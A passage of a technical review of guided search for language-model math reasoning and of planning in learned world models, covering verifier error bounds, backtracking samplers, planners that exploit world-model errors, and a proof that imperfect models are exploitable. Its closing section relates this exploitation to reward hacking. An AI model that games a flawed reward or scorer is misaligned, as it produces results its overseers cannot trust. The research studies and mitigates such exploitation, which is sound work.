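Choosing candidates at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, kept a usable candidate more often than taking the top scores. On the unfamiliar problems, even a nearly uniform random choice did so 11.2 points more often. These gains are for single selections, not whole searches.

Coverage is the right measure when an exact checker can pick out a correct solution, as in theorem proving. It also favors repeated sampling, because the paths in a beam often share their early steps and therefore their early mistakes. The case against guided search is weaker when a system must return a single answer, as most must. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured single-answer accuracy on 23 sets of math problems, using one 7-billion-parameter model and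 its matching process verifier. Best-of-8 scored 72.7% and the better of two beam searches scored 71.9%. That difference is within the noise, but the beam search generated considerably more text.

They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which completes a solution from each new partial one and passes the finished solution's score back to the steps that led there. It scored 71.2%, also within the noise. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, scored only 46.0%. The difference is consistent with how reliable the scores were, since best-first search relies on early scores and Monte Carlo tree search relies on scores for finished solutions. The scores' correlation with the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier.

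### A lower bound on failure

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derive a minimum failure rate for such searches. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation still reaches the right answer. A verifier's score is the true value plus a bounded systematic error and independent Gaussian noise. Suppose a search with a beam width of one chooses among n viable and m non-viable candidates. Let g be the largest lead of any viable candidate over any non-viable one before the noise, in standard deviations of the noise. Then, for any number a,

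P(the search picks a non-viable candidate) ≥ Φ(a)^n · [1 − Φ(a + g)^m],

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a. The proof sets a cutoff a standard deviations above the best noise-free score of a viable candidate. The first factor is the least possible chance that all viable candidates stay below the cutoff, and the second is the least possible chance that some non-viable candidate exceeds it. If both happen, the search fails. The value of a that makes the product largest gives the strongest bound.

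With a beam width of w, at least w non-viable candidates must exceed the cutoff, so the second factor becomes the binomial probability that this happens. The table gives the bound for g = 2, assuming the same conditions at each of 20 steps.

| Viable | Non-viable | Beam width | Minimum failure per step | Minimum failure over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 8.6% | 84% |
| 2 | 72 | 1 | 21% | 99% |
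| 8 | 72 | 1 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 0.8% | 15% |

A weaker language model generates more non-viable candidates for each viable one, which raises the minimum. Drawing four times as many candidates of both kinds lowers the minimum. This agrees with the robot's Gaussian example, in which more search still improved the result. Independent Gaussian noise therefore explains why a guided search often fails, but not why it would get worse as it draws more candidates. For that to happen, there must be errors like the glass doors, or the verifier must be systematically wrong about a kind of step.

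A wider beam helps a lot in this calculation, though the minimum never reaches zero. The benefit depends on the noise being independent. In the ticket problem, the two wrong continuations scored highly for the same reason, so a beam width of two gave little protection.

### Keeping partial solutions that differ

Joo and Klabjan's repair deals with such shared errors. Their "maximin" search chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest value of

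(sum of the scores) − B · √(sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs in the set, including each solution with itself).

Similarity is computed from the verifier's internal representation of the text and ranges from 0 for unrelated partial solutions to 1 for identical ones. Joo and Klabjan assume that the verifier's error varies smoothly, so that similar partial solutions have similar errors, and that B bounds the error function in a suitable norm. Under these assumptions, the subtracted term is exactly the largest total error the set could have, so the set's total true value is at least the corrected score.

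In the ticket problem, the two "cancel out" continuations have scores totaling 1.82. If they count as identical, their penalty is 2B. Replacing the weaker one with the correct continuation gives a total of 1.80 and, if the two are unrelated, a penalty of 1.41B. The search then keeps the correct continuation whenever B is above about 0.034.

If B is large enough, the bound holds for any number of candidates. But knowing B requires true values for partial solutions, which are rarely available. Joo and Klabjan instead set B from how much the verifier's scores vary within a solution, which they don't present as an estimate of the true error. The assumption also leaves out the independent noise behind their failure bound. In addition, a high total value doesn't ensure that any particular solution in the set is viable.

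They tested the method with two small language models, a process verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, and budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. It improved on ordinary verifier-guided beam search by a relative average of 17% to 35%, with almost no extra running time. Most of this improvement comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, where a few more correct answers produce a large relative gain. In one case accuracy rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, an 88% relative gain from solving about two more problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 percentage points. Compared with best-of-N, the gain on those two benchmarks was 0.4 to 4.4 points, which is modest but reverses the usual result that step-by-step guidance adds nothing.

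### Sampling and backtracking instead of maximizing

Beam search can fail even with perfect scores. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a partial answer as the average reward over the base model's continuations, which developers can estimate by letting the model finish the answer many times. But the partial answer with the highest average may not lead to the best continuation.

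In their example, with the length set to 20, an answer is a string of binary digits, and the base model picks each digit at random. An answer that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and no reward otherwise. Starting with 0 is therefore worth 1/1,024 on average, half as much as starting with 1. There are 512 ten-digit prefixes that start with 1, and all of them score higher than any that starts with 0. Beam search with a width of up to 512 therefore drops every prefix that starts with 0 by the tenth digit and ends with a reward of 1/512.

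Rohatgi and colleagues sample answers instead of maximizing the reward. Their target distribution gives each answer a probability proportional to its reward times its probability under the base model. In the example, answers with a reward of 1 have a third of the target's probability, so ten draws include at least one of them 98% of the time. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to right answers.

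With exact values, a system can sample from the target distribution by choosing each next step with probability proportional to its base probability times the value of the resulting partial answer. But small errors in the values accumulate. Suppose every answer should be a random string of the letters a and b, but the verifier's values are 10% too high for partial answers that end in a. The sampler then picks the letter a 52.4% of the time. A string of 10,000 letters contains about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, which is nearly five standard deviations too many.

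Their algorithm, VGB, corrects this by sometimes erasing a step. From the current partial answer, it repeats the following:

1. With probability one half, stay put. This is a technical device that makes the random walk settle down.
2. Otherwise, give each possible next step a weight equal to its base probability times the estimated value of the extended answer. Give erasing the last step a weight equal to the estimated value of the current answer.
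3. Move at random in proportion to these weights.

Overestimating a partial answer's value makes the walk more likely to enter it, but also more likely to leave it by erasing. These effects cancel exactly, so in the long run the relative probabilities of finished answers depend only on their base probabilities and final rewards, not on the estimates for partial answers.

The theorem assumes that the final reward is exact and that every estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. For answers of H steps, VGB then gets as close to the target as desired in a number of moves proportional to H²(1 + ε)⁴, up to logarithmic factors. If the walk stops at an unfinished answer, the system has to run it again, up to about H times. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of two require up to 16 times as many moves but don't distort the result. Longer runs also can't overshoot, because they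 bring the output closer to a fixed target rather than pushing scores ever higher.

Both assumptions are demanding. The error limit must hold for every partial answer, which no finite test can confirm. If the final reward is also learned, the target distribution favors overrated answers. A second theorem allows errors in the final reward and limits only the average ratios of estimated to true values and of true to estimated values under the target distribution, but its guarantee is much weaker. Except for answers that together hold a fraction δ of the target's probability, each answer's output probability is at least its target probability divided by 48H(1 + ε)²/δ. For H = 20 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that divisor is 38,400.

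A small mean squared error was enough for the χ² method on whole answers, but it is not enough for step-by-step search. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the logarithms of the estimated values have a small mean squared error under both the base and the target distribution. In these cases, any algorithm without access to the true final reward can still undersample a quarter of the target's probability by a factor of more than 2^(H−3). Early choices lead the search to partial answers that are rare under the base distribution, where individual errors can be very large even when the average error is small.

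*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a related method, particle filtering, which keeps a population of partial answers and resamples them at each step in proportion to weights from a process verifier. Low-scoring partial answers can survive, but the method usually cannot undo a step. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether particle filtering has guarantees like VGB's.

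Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on completing strings of brackets, writing test cases for a Python function and writing sentences without the letter e. On the Python task, the lengths of VGB's test cases matched the target distribution better than those from the sampler without backtracking (an error of 70 against 92), and the two sets of test cases were about equally varied. VGB generally needed more computation. The version they ran stops at the first finished answer, which saves time but can bias the output, so the theorems do not cover it. Their main experiments did not include the mathematical problems on which beam search had done worse than plain sampling.

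## Planning robot actions inside a learned world model

A robot that plans ahead must score outcomes it has only predicted, whereas a verifier scores text that already exists. The robot's predictions can therefore be wrong as well as its scores, and prediction errors compound because the model bases each prediction on the one before. In simulation, researchers can execute any plan and compare the result with the prediction. Several groups did this in 2026 for publicly released world models.

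### Latent world models

Predicting every pixel of the next camera image is hard, and most pixels don't matter for the task. A latent world model instead predicts a latent state, a set of numbers that describes the image. Its encoder turns an image into a latent state, and its predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. Developers train the predictor on recorded trajectories, minimizing the squared distance between its output and the encoding of the actual next image. DINO-WM, one of the most studied of these models, uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder, while LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns its encoder and predictor together.

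The user specifies the goal as an image. To evaluate a plan, the planner encodes the current image, applies the predictor once for each action, and compares the final prediction with the encoded goal:

predicted cost = ‖ẑ_final − z_goal‖².

A low cost corresponds to a high predicted score in the earlier sections.

### The cross-entropy method and its alternatives

Most of these systems search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). With the settings released for DINO-WM, it works as follows:

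1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution that starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every number in the plan.
2. Predict the outcome of each sequence and compute its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Set the distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the 30.
5. Repeat until there have been 30 iterations, then return the mean as the plan.

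One plan therefore takes 9,000 simulated futures. The search narrows quickly, so CEM can miss a good plan that lies far from its first samples. For example, if the cost depended on a single number and fell steadily as that number rose, one iteration would move the mean from 0 to about 1.75 and shrink the standard deviation from 1 to 0.41. The mean would never get much past 3, no matter how many iterations followed.

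Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples many sequences, but it averages them with weights that fall exponentially with cost instead of keeping a fixed number. Gradient-based planners differentiate through the world model to calculate how the final cost would change with each action. They then adjust all the actions slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeat. This needs far fewer simulated futures, but can get stuck in a poor plan that no small adjustment improves.

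### Longer searches that lose solved problems

Benchmarks usually report whether the robot eventually reaches the goal after replanning, which hides what happens within a single search. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed CEM's plan after every iteration, each time from the starting position. In the Wall task, an agent must pass through a door to reach a point in the other room. With DINO-WM, the plan's success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which is the same distance computed from the image actually reached in the simulator, rose after iteration 11.

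CEM found a working plan for 122 of the 148 problems at some iteration but finished with one for only 58, losing 52% of the problems it had solved. Tian and colleagues ran this test on thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. The planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems it had solved in seven combinations, and at most 8% in the other six.

This loss rate overstates exploitation somewhat. The final plan gets one chance to succeed and the earlier plans get 29, so a plan that hovers around the success threshold can count as lost by bad luck. The falling success curve is better evidence because it compares single plans. The fall is large on Wall, but on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, LeWM's success rate fell only from 0.68 to 0.64. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77, and stopping early gave no benefit when Tian and colleagues chose the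 stopping point on separate problems.

They also executed 50 candidates from the same iteration on Wall. At iteration 10, the true difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference. By iteration 20, it was only 44% as large. In the first section's example with Gaussian errors, it was always half as large. The percentage probably dropped because CEM had discarded the clearly bad plans by then. The remaining candidates differed little in true cost, so the model's errors decided the ranking.

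### Mislabeled positions in the Wall data

Much of the damage on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. DINO-WM learns from camera images and the agent's stored positions. In the released Wall data, one unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and so predicted half the real change in position. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large.

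The model's validation loss looked normal because the test data contained the same error as the training data. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 0.39 to 0.82 and the loss rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original labels reached a success rate of only 0.42 on 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training. The most severe case of exploitation in the study was therefore largely due to a data error that ordinary testing missed. That error doesn't explain LeWM's smaller losses on Cube.

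### Why clipping and novelty scores failed

Many of the failing Wall plans used unusually large actions, which can be prevented by clipping every sampled action to the range in the training data. Clipping raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3% of the actions were outside the range before clipping. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted, which limits on single actions cannot prevent.

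Clipping is still necessary on some tasks. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) clips actions on Push-T, a task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block into position, because unbounded CEM drove the agent out of the arena. On Cube, clipping lowered success by a few points.

Novelty scores, which measure how unlike the training data a predicted trajectory is, did no better. Tian and colleagues judged each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, and the best other novelty score reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. These scores fail because the planner selects trajectories predicted to end at the goal, and the goal resembles the training data. On Cube, the predicted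 final states of 95% of failing plans were as close to the training data as a real image is.

### Earlier penalties and ensembles

Earlier work tried to keep the planner near familiar transitions by penalizing unfamiliar ones in the score, a form of pessimism. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019) trained a second network to give low "energy" to transitions resembling the data and high energy to others, then subtracted a multiple of that energy from the predicted reward. On Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, CEM without the penalty found plans with high predicted reward that earned much less when executed. With the penalty, the predicted and earned rewards stayed close.

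When the penalty was added to an ensemble of dynamics models, trained separately so that their disagreement indicates uncertainty, the return on Half-cheetah rose from 10,955 to 13,052. A similar penalty, based on how much a denoising network would alter a transition, gave 12,967. Individual results varied by about 3,000, so these scores don't show which penalty is better. Neither penalty helped on three tasks with fewer action dimensions.

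In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) scored each plan by its average reward across an ensemble. With deterministic models, this doubled the reward for catching a ball in a cup and raised it by up to 20% on other tasks. Every model they trained for a simulated humanoid failed, and CEM found actions that made the predicted humanoid float in midair. Low prediction error was also a poor guide to planning performance. Training models to predict further ahead kept reducing the error, but beyond about five steps it also reduced the reward on some tasks.

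Tian and colleagues penalized disagreement among five predictors, which raised success on the Wall task from 0.39 to 0.61. This penalty can only catch errors on which the predictors differ, and predictors trained on the same wrong labels may agree on a wrong prediction.

### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues' own fix is to compare a plan with the future the model predicts for it. They train a small network to infer the actions that led from one latent state to the next, then apply it to the predicted states. If the inferred actions don't match the planned ones, the model has predicted a future that the planned actions would not normally produce.

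DINO-WM and LeWM predict one latent state for every block of five actions, so a network may be unable to recover the individual actions from the predicted states. If an action is a single number, the blocks (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 2, 0, 0) both add up to 5 and may take the agent to the same place. A network that guessed each action separately would therefore penalize good plans. On TwoRoom, such a network did no better than predicting the average action, while a network that predicted only the sum explained 96% of the sum's variance, so the check compares sums. If the plan's actions add up to 5 but the network infers a sum of 2 from the predicted states, the mismatch is (2 − 5)² = 9.

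The planner adds the average mismatch r over all blocks to the predicted cost, with a weight λ that it rescales at every iteration so that both terms have a similar influence. It then prefers a working plan to a failing one if

λ · [r(failing) − r(working)] > cost(working) − cost(failing).

So the failing plan's mismatch must be larger by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken preference. The next table gives the success rates of single plans. For MPPI, the loss rates are for the average plan, but the success rates are for a sampled plan, as in the released planner.

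| World model | Task | Planner | Solved problems later lost | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
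| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time on Wall and Cube and needs no retraining of the world model. It helped all seven combinations with high loss rates, though only slightly on Reacher, where the actions are torques on a two-link arm and their sum is less informative about the resulting motion. Where the planner rarely lost solved problems, the check brought no significant gain, and success was often lower with it. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the loss rate first, which takes about 50 problems.

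Replanning narrows the gap, though on Cube the check still raised success from 0.70 to 0.81. On Wall the check made almost no difference (0.89 against 0.88), because the standard procedure there stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the plans deteriorate, and because the second plan corrects most of the first plan's failures.

With the check, tripling the number of candidates on Wall left success almost unchanged at 0.78, but doubling the iterations to 60 lowered it from 0.76 to 0.65. So a longer search still finds plans that pass the check but fail. The penalty comes from a learned network and doesn't bound the true cost, unlike the error bounds for control from camera images described later. The penalty also can't detect an error that leaves the robot's own predicted movement consistent with its actions.

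### Retraining on the planner's mistakes

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, found an error that may be of this kind. On Cube, LeWM predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed it. Their planner RP1, a network trained to improve plans against the frozen world model, had learned to rely on these imaginary grasps. Better search cannot correct such an error, so they executed RP1's plans, fine-tuned the world model on the resulting failures, and retrained the planner.

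Success on Cube rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWM and from 85.3% to 93.3% with another world model, PLDM. These percentages overstate how well every planner performs, because doing nothing solves 56% of the problems. As a share of the remaining problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with LeWM and from 66.6% to 84.8% with PLDM. After retraining, LeWM predicted these imaginary grasps much less often, but Sommer and Schilling report that the method reduces exploitation without eliminating it.

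*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of retraining DINO-WM. In online retraining, a gradient-based planner proposes plans, a simulator executes them, and the model trains on the results. Adversarial retraining needs no simulator. It makes small changes to the latent states and actions in the training data, chosen to increase the prediction error as much as possible, and trains the model to predict the correct next state despite them. This smooths the predicted cost, so gradients lead to poor plans less often.

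Each cell lists three success rates in percent, first for the released model, then after online retraining, and then after adversarial retraining. Adam is a common form of gradient descent.

| Planner | Push-T | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, single plan | 54 / 52 / 82 | 24 / 14 / 70 | 10 / 18 / 34 |
| Adam, replanning | 76 / 76 / 92 | 68 / 88 / 94 | 80 / 80 / 94 |
| CEM, single plan | 78 / 90 / 94 | 90 / 62 / 88 | 74 / 54 / 30 |
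| CEM, replanning | 92 / 92 / 92 | 90 / 96 / 98 | 82 / 90 / 94 |

Adversarial retraining helped gradient-based planning everywhere. With replanning, it matched or beat CEM on the released model, and took about a tenth of the time. But it lowered the success of single CEM plans on Wall from 74% to 30%, and online retraining lowered it to 54%. Retraining on the errors that one planner finds may leave, or create, others that a different planner finds. (The 74% is also far above the 39% that Tian and colleagues measured for 30 iterations of CEM on Wall, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.)

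Adversarial retraining changes only the predictor, but Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) prove in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* that no predictor can be robust to manipulated images if the encoder gives two different situations the same latent state.

Executing bad plans to collect data can be dangerous or expensive outside a simulator. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two imagined trajectories looks more physically realistic, mostly in situations where an ensemble disagrees. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success might prefer a trajectory that cuts through a wall. With 1,600 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 83.8% to 96.5% in 5×5 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20×20 mazes. A program that knew the true dynamics supplied the answers, so the test leaves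 out human error. The test also measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether plans succeeded. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call exploitation essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, citing the theorem explained in the next section.

### Removing the least reliable gradients

A gradient-based planner can also exploit errors that no sampled plan would reach, because it follows the model's gradients directly. *GRASP*, by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, attributes this problem to the gradients with respect to states. Training trajectories cover only a thin slice of the possible latent states, so a small change that moves a state off that slice can make the model wrongly predict that the robot has reached the goal. Gradients with respect to actions are more reliable because actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them densely.

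Their planner treats the intermediate states as adjustable variables alongside the actions and penalizes any gap between a state and the model's prediction of it. It then makes three changes to ordinary gradient descent:

- It blocks gradients through the predictor's state input, so that the predictor is differentiated only with respect to actions.
- It adds random noise to the intermediate states, which helps the search leave poor plans.
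- At intervals, it runs the whole plan through the model from the start and refines it there, which brings the intermediate states back to a sequence the model can produce.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) describes optimizing all time steps in parallel as an advantage for long plans. On Push-T with a horizon of 40, GRASP succeeded 59.0% of the time, compared with 61.4% for CEM and 51.0% for plain gradient descent. At a horizon of 60, GRASP succeeded 26.2% of the time, CEM 7.2% and gradient descent 16.4%. At 80, the rates were 10.4%, 2.8% and 6.4%, in the same order. On Reacher, GRASP succeeded 70% of the time and CEM 38%. These results show better planning, but they don't show whether the improvement came from less exploitation of the model's errors or from easier optimization, and GRASP still chooses actions by predicted cost.

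### Failures that a better search would avoid

Many planning failures are not caused by the model overrating a plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) took problems with known solutions and computed the model's predicted cost for each solution. If the known solution had a lower predicted cost than every candidate CEM had tried, the search had missed it. If some candidate's predicted cost was as low or lower, the model's scoring was at fault.

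On Push-T, the search had missed the solution in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures. There, the predicted cost separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of only 0.54. Computing the same cost from the real outcomes raised the AUROC to 0.94, so the problem was in the predictions rather than the measure of distance. Among plans for the same task, the predicted cost ranked the successful one first only 25% of the time, which is worse than chance.

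With four times as many candidates, DINO-WM solved 70 of 96 Push-T problems instead of 62, and JEPA-WM solved 70 instead of 68. On Metaworld, the extra candidates lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. With JEPA-WM they rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

For new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 recorded action sequences whose start and end positions matched best. Executing the average of these sequences without the world model solved 127 of 168 tasks, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87. They also made DINO-WM's predictor less accurate on Push-T by storing its weights with fewer bits. The share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% at full precision to 80% with 6 bits and 91% with 4. Whether more search helps therefore depends on the model's accuracy as well as the task.

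On the Wall task, Jia and colleagues found that the search had missed the solution in 19 of 25 failures, while Tian and colleagues had found severe exploitation. Both findings can hold, because each group sampled its own problems and the plan CEM chose may have been scored incorrectly even when the search missed the solution.

Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, estimate the planner's share of failures by changing only how CEM samples actions, while keeping the world model, cost and search budget fixed. The released CEM draws the five actions in a block independently, so they largely cancel out. If each draw has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.45, compared with 0.89 for block averages in the Push-T data. Yin and colleagues instead draw one action per block and hold it for all five steps. Across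 three world models and three tasks, this reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, so at least 55% of the original failures were avoidable without changing the model. Allowing for chance, the lower limit is 38%.

Yin and colleagues count a failure as the planner's if any other planner with the same model and budget could avoid it, so these failures include some in which the model overrated the chosen plan. They also found that holding actions can cause exploitation. With held actions, a planner that returns the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost fell from 52 to 34 successes out of 96 on Push-T. In a sample of 24 tasks, 35% of its five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM, and its median true cost was four times the predicted one. CEM returns the average of its best candidates, which seems to protect it from its most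 extreme errors.

### Correcting errors by replanning

Replanning corrects many early failures. In Yin and colleagues' tests on Wall and PointMaze, the released CEM had failed in 179 of 600 episodes after its first plan, but in only 33 after its third. Replanning helped much less on Push-T, where one model's failures fell only from 23 to 19 out of 150.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) reports only a small gap between its planner's predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, which requires swinging a two-link pendulum upright. Spieler and Behnke suggest that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step kept the errors small. Their planner also searches very little. It starts from five action sequences proposed by a trained policy, improves each with one gradient step, and penalizes disagreement in an ensemble of value estimates. The version they tested needs 75 model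 evaluations per step, compared with 120,000 for a CEM planner on the same tasks. More gradient steps or a longer horizon lowered performance in some environments, so the small gap is evidence that predicted returns are accurate under light search near familiar behavior, but little evidence that they stay accurate under heavier search.

How often the robot replans also affects how the planner should score its plans. A planner may score a plan by the predicted state after H steps, although the robot executes only the first K steps before planning again, so the robot may never reach the state that determined the score. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026) shows that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad. Scoring the predicted state after K steps instead repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom, and summing the cost over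 all steps substantially repaired planning on a broader set of standard tasks.

On a version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the agent must first move away from the goal, no such change was enough. The best cost-based planner succeeded 26.5% of the time, while a system that steered through intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction cannot ensure that the distance between latent states reflects the number of steps between them. Stretching one coordinate of the latent space, and adjusting the encoder and predictor to match, leaves every prediction equally accurate but can change which of two goals is closer. When they replaced the distance with a learned estimate of the remaining steps, CEM's success on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away rose from 13.3% to 73.0% with LeWM but fell slightly with PLDM, from 52.0% to 49.3%.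 On Reacher, the learned estimate made CEM worse with both models.

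## A proof that imperfect world models can be exploited, and a safe planning horizon

The exploited errors in the previous section had particular causes, such as mislabeled positions or imaginary grasps, and retraining removed some of the errors. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect model is almost never safe from exploitation if the planner can choose from a broad enough range of policies. They also calculate how far ahead a planner can look before the errors in a model of given accuracy can mislead it by more than a chosen amount.

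### Policies in the wrong order

In this proof, a world model is exploitable if some policy has a higher predicted value than another but a lower real value. Both values are calculated with the same reward function, discount factor and starting states, so only the dynamics differ.

Suppose a delivery by the parcel robot is worth 1 point and γ is 0.9. Under one policy, the robot takes the corridor and arrives after ten steps, which is worth 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 both in the model and in reality. Under the other, it heads for a glass door that the model represents as an open doorway. The model predicts arrival after four steps, worth 0.9^4 ≈ 0.66, but the policy's real value is 0 because the robot never gets past the glass. The model therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

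Some wrong models never rank a worse policy above a better one. A model is called trivial if every policy has the same value under it, so it ranks no policy above another. Two models are equivalent if they put all policies in the same order. For example, a model that is wrong only about which parking bay the robot ends up in after its last delivery is equivalent to the true model, because the parking bay doesn't affect the reward.

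### Why almost every wrong model is exploitable

The main theorem concerns MDPs with finitely many states and actions, and policies that assign a probability to each action in each state. Suppose the set of available policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Then any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable.

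For example, suppose a robot leaves its depot, arrives by chance at junction A or junction B, and must turn left at either one to make its delivery. It arrives at A with probability 1/3 and at B with probability 2/3, but the model reverses these probabilities. Let p be the probability that the policy turns left at A, and q the probability that it turns left at B. Without discounting, the predicted value is (2p + q)/3 and the real value is (p + 2q)/3. Raising p by 0.03 and lowering q by 0.03 raises the predicted value by 0.01 but lowers the real value by 0.01, so the model ranks the original and changed policies in the wrong order.

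The general proof uses gradients, which give the rate at which a value changes with each probability in the policy. In the example, the gradient is (2/3, 1/3) for the predicted value and (1/3, 2/3) for the real one. Whenever the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises the predicted value and lowers the real one. Because the subset is open, the policy stays inside it if the change is small enough.

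In the remaining case, the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open subset. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and if the gradients of two such functions line up in a small region, they line up everywhere. Policies with equal predicted values then have equal real values, and a higher predicted value always means a higher real value. The models are therefore equivalent, which contradicts the theorem's conditions.

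Equivalence is easily broken, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues show with a three-state model whose transition probabilities are 70% the real ones and 30% pure chance. This model ranks policies correctly as long as each policy uses the same mix of two actions in every state, but that family has only one adjustable number and contains no open subset. If the mix can differ between states, the gradients no longer point in the same direction. At the policy that always takes the better action, the effects of the three states' action probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 0.31 : 0.17 in reality and 1 : 0.40 : 0.25 under the model. By the theorem, the model is then exploitable.

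Considering only good policies doesn't rule out exploitation, because the set of all policies within any positive distance of the best value contains an open subset. So does the set of policies that take one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

### How exploitation differs from reward hacking

The theorem extends an earlier one about rewards by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy scores higher than another under the first function but lower under the second. They proved that any two nontrivial reward functions that are not equivalent to each other are hackable on any policy set containing an open subset.

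Their proof relies on visit counts, meaning how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of each visit count times the corresponding reward, so it is linear in the visit counts for any reward function. This argument fails when the dynamics model is wrong, because the same policy then has different visit counts in the model and in reality. Bhamidipaty and colleagues work with action probabilities instead, and their theorem covers both wrong rewards and wrong dynamics.

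Any case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking by keeping the real dynamics and defining a new reward. For each state and action, the new reward is the number of visits under the overrated policy minus the number under the policy that should have ranked above it. For the glass-door robot, this reward is positive for pushing against the glass and negative for using the corridor. The overrated policy then scores higher by the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, which is always positive.

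An error in the dynamics model can't always reproduce the effect of an error in the reward function. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever it takes the correct action for its current state. A policy that is always correct earns 1/(1−γ) and one that is always wrong earns 0, wherever the actions lead. Wrong dynamics therefore can't make the second policy score higher than the first, although a wrong reward function can.

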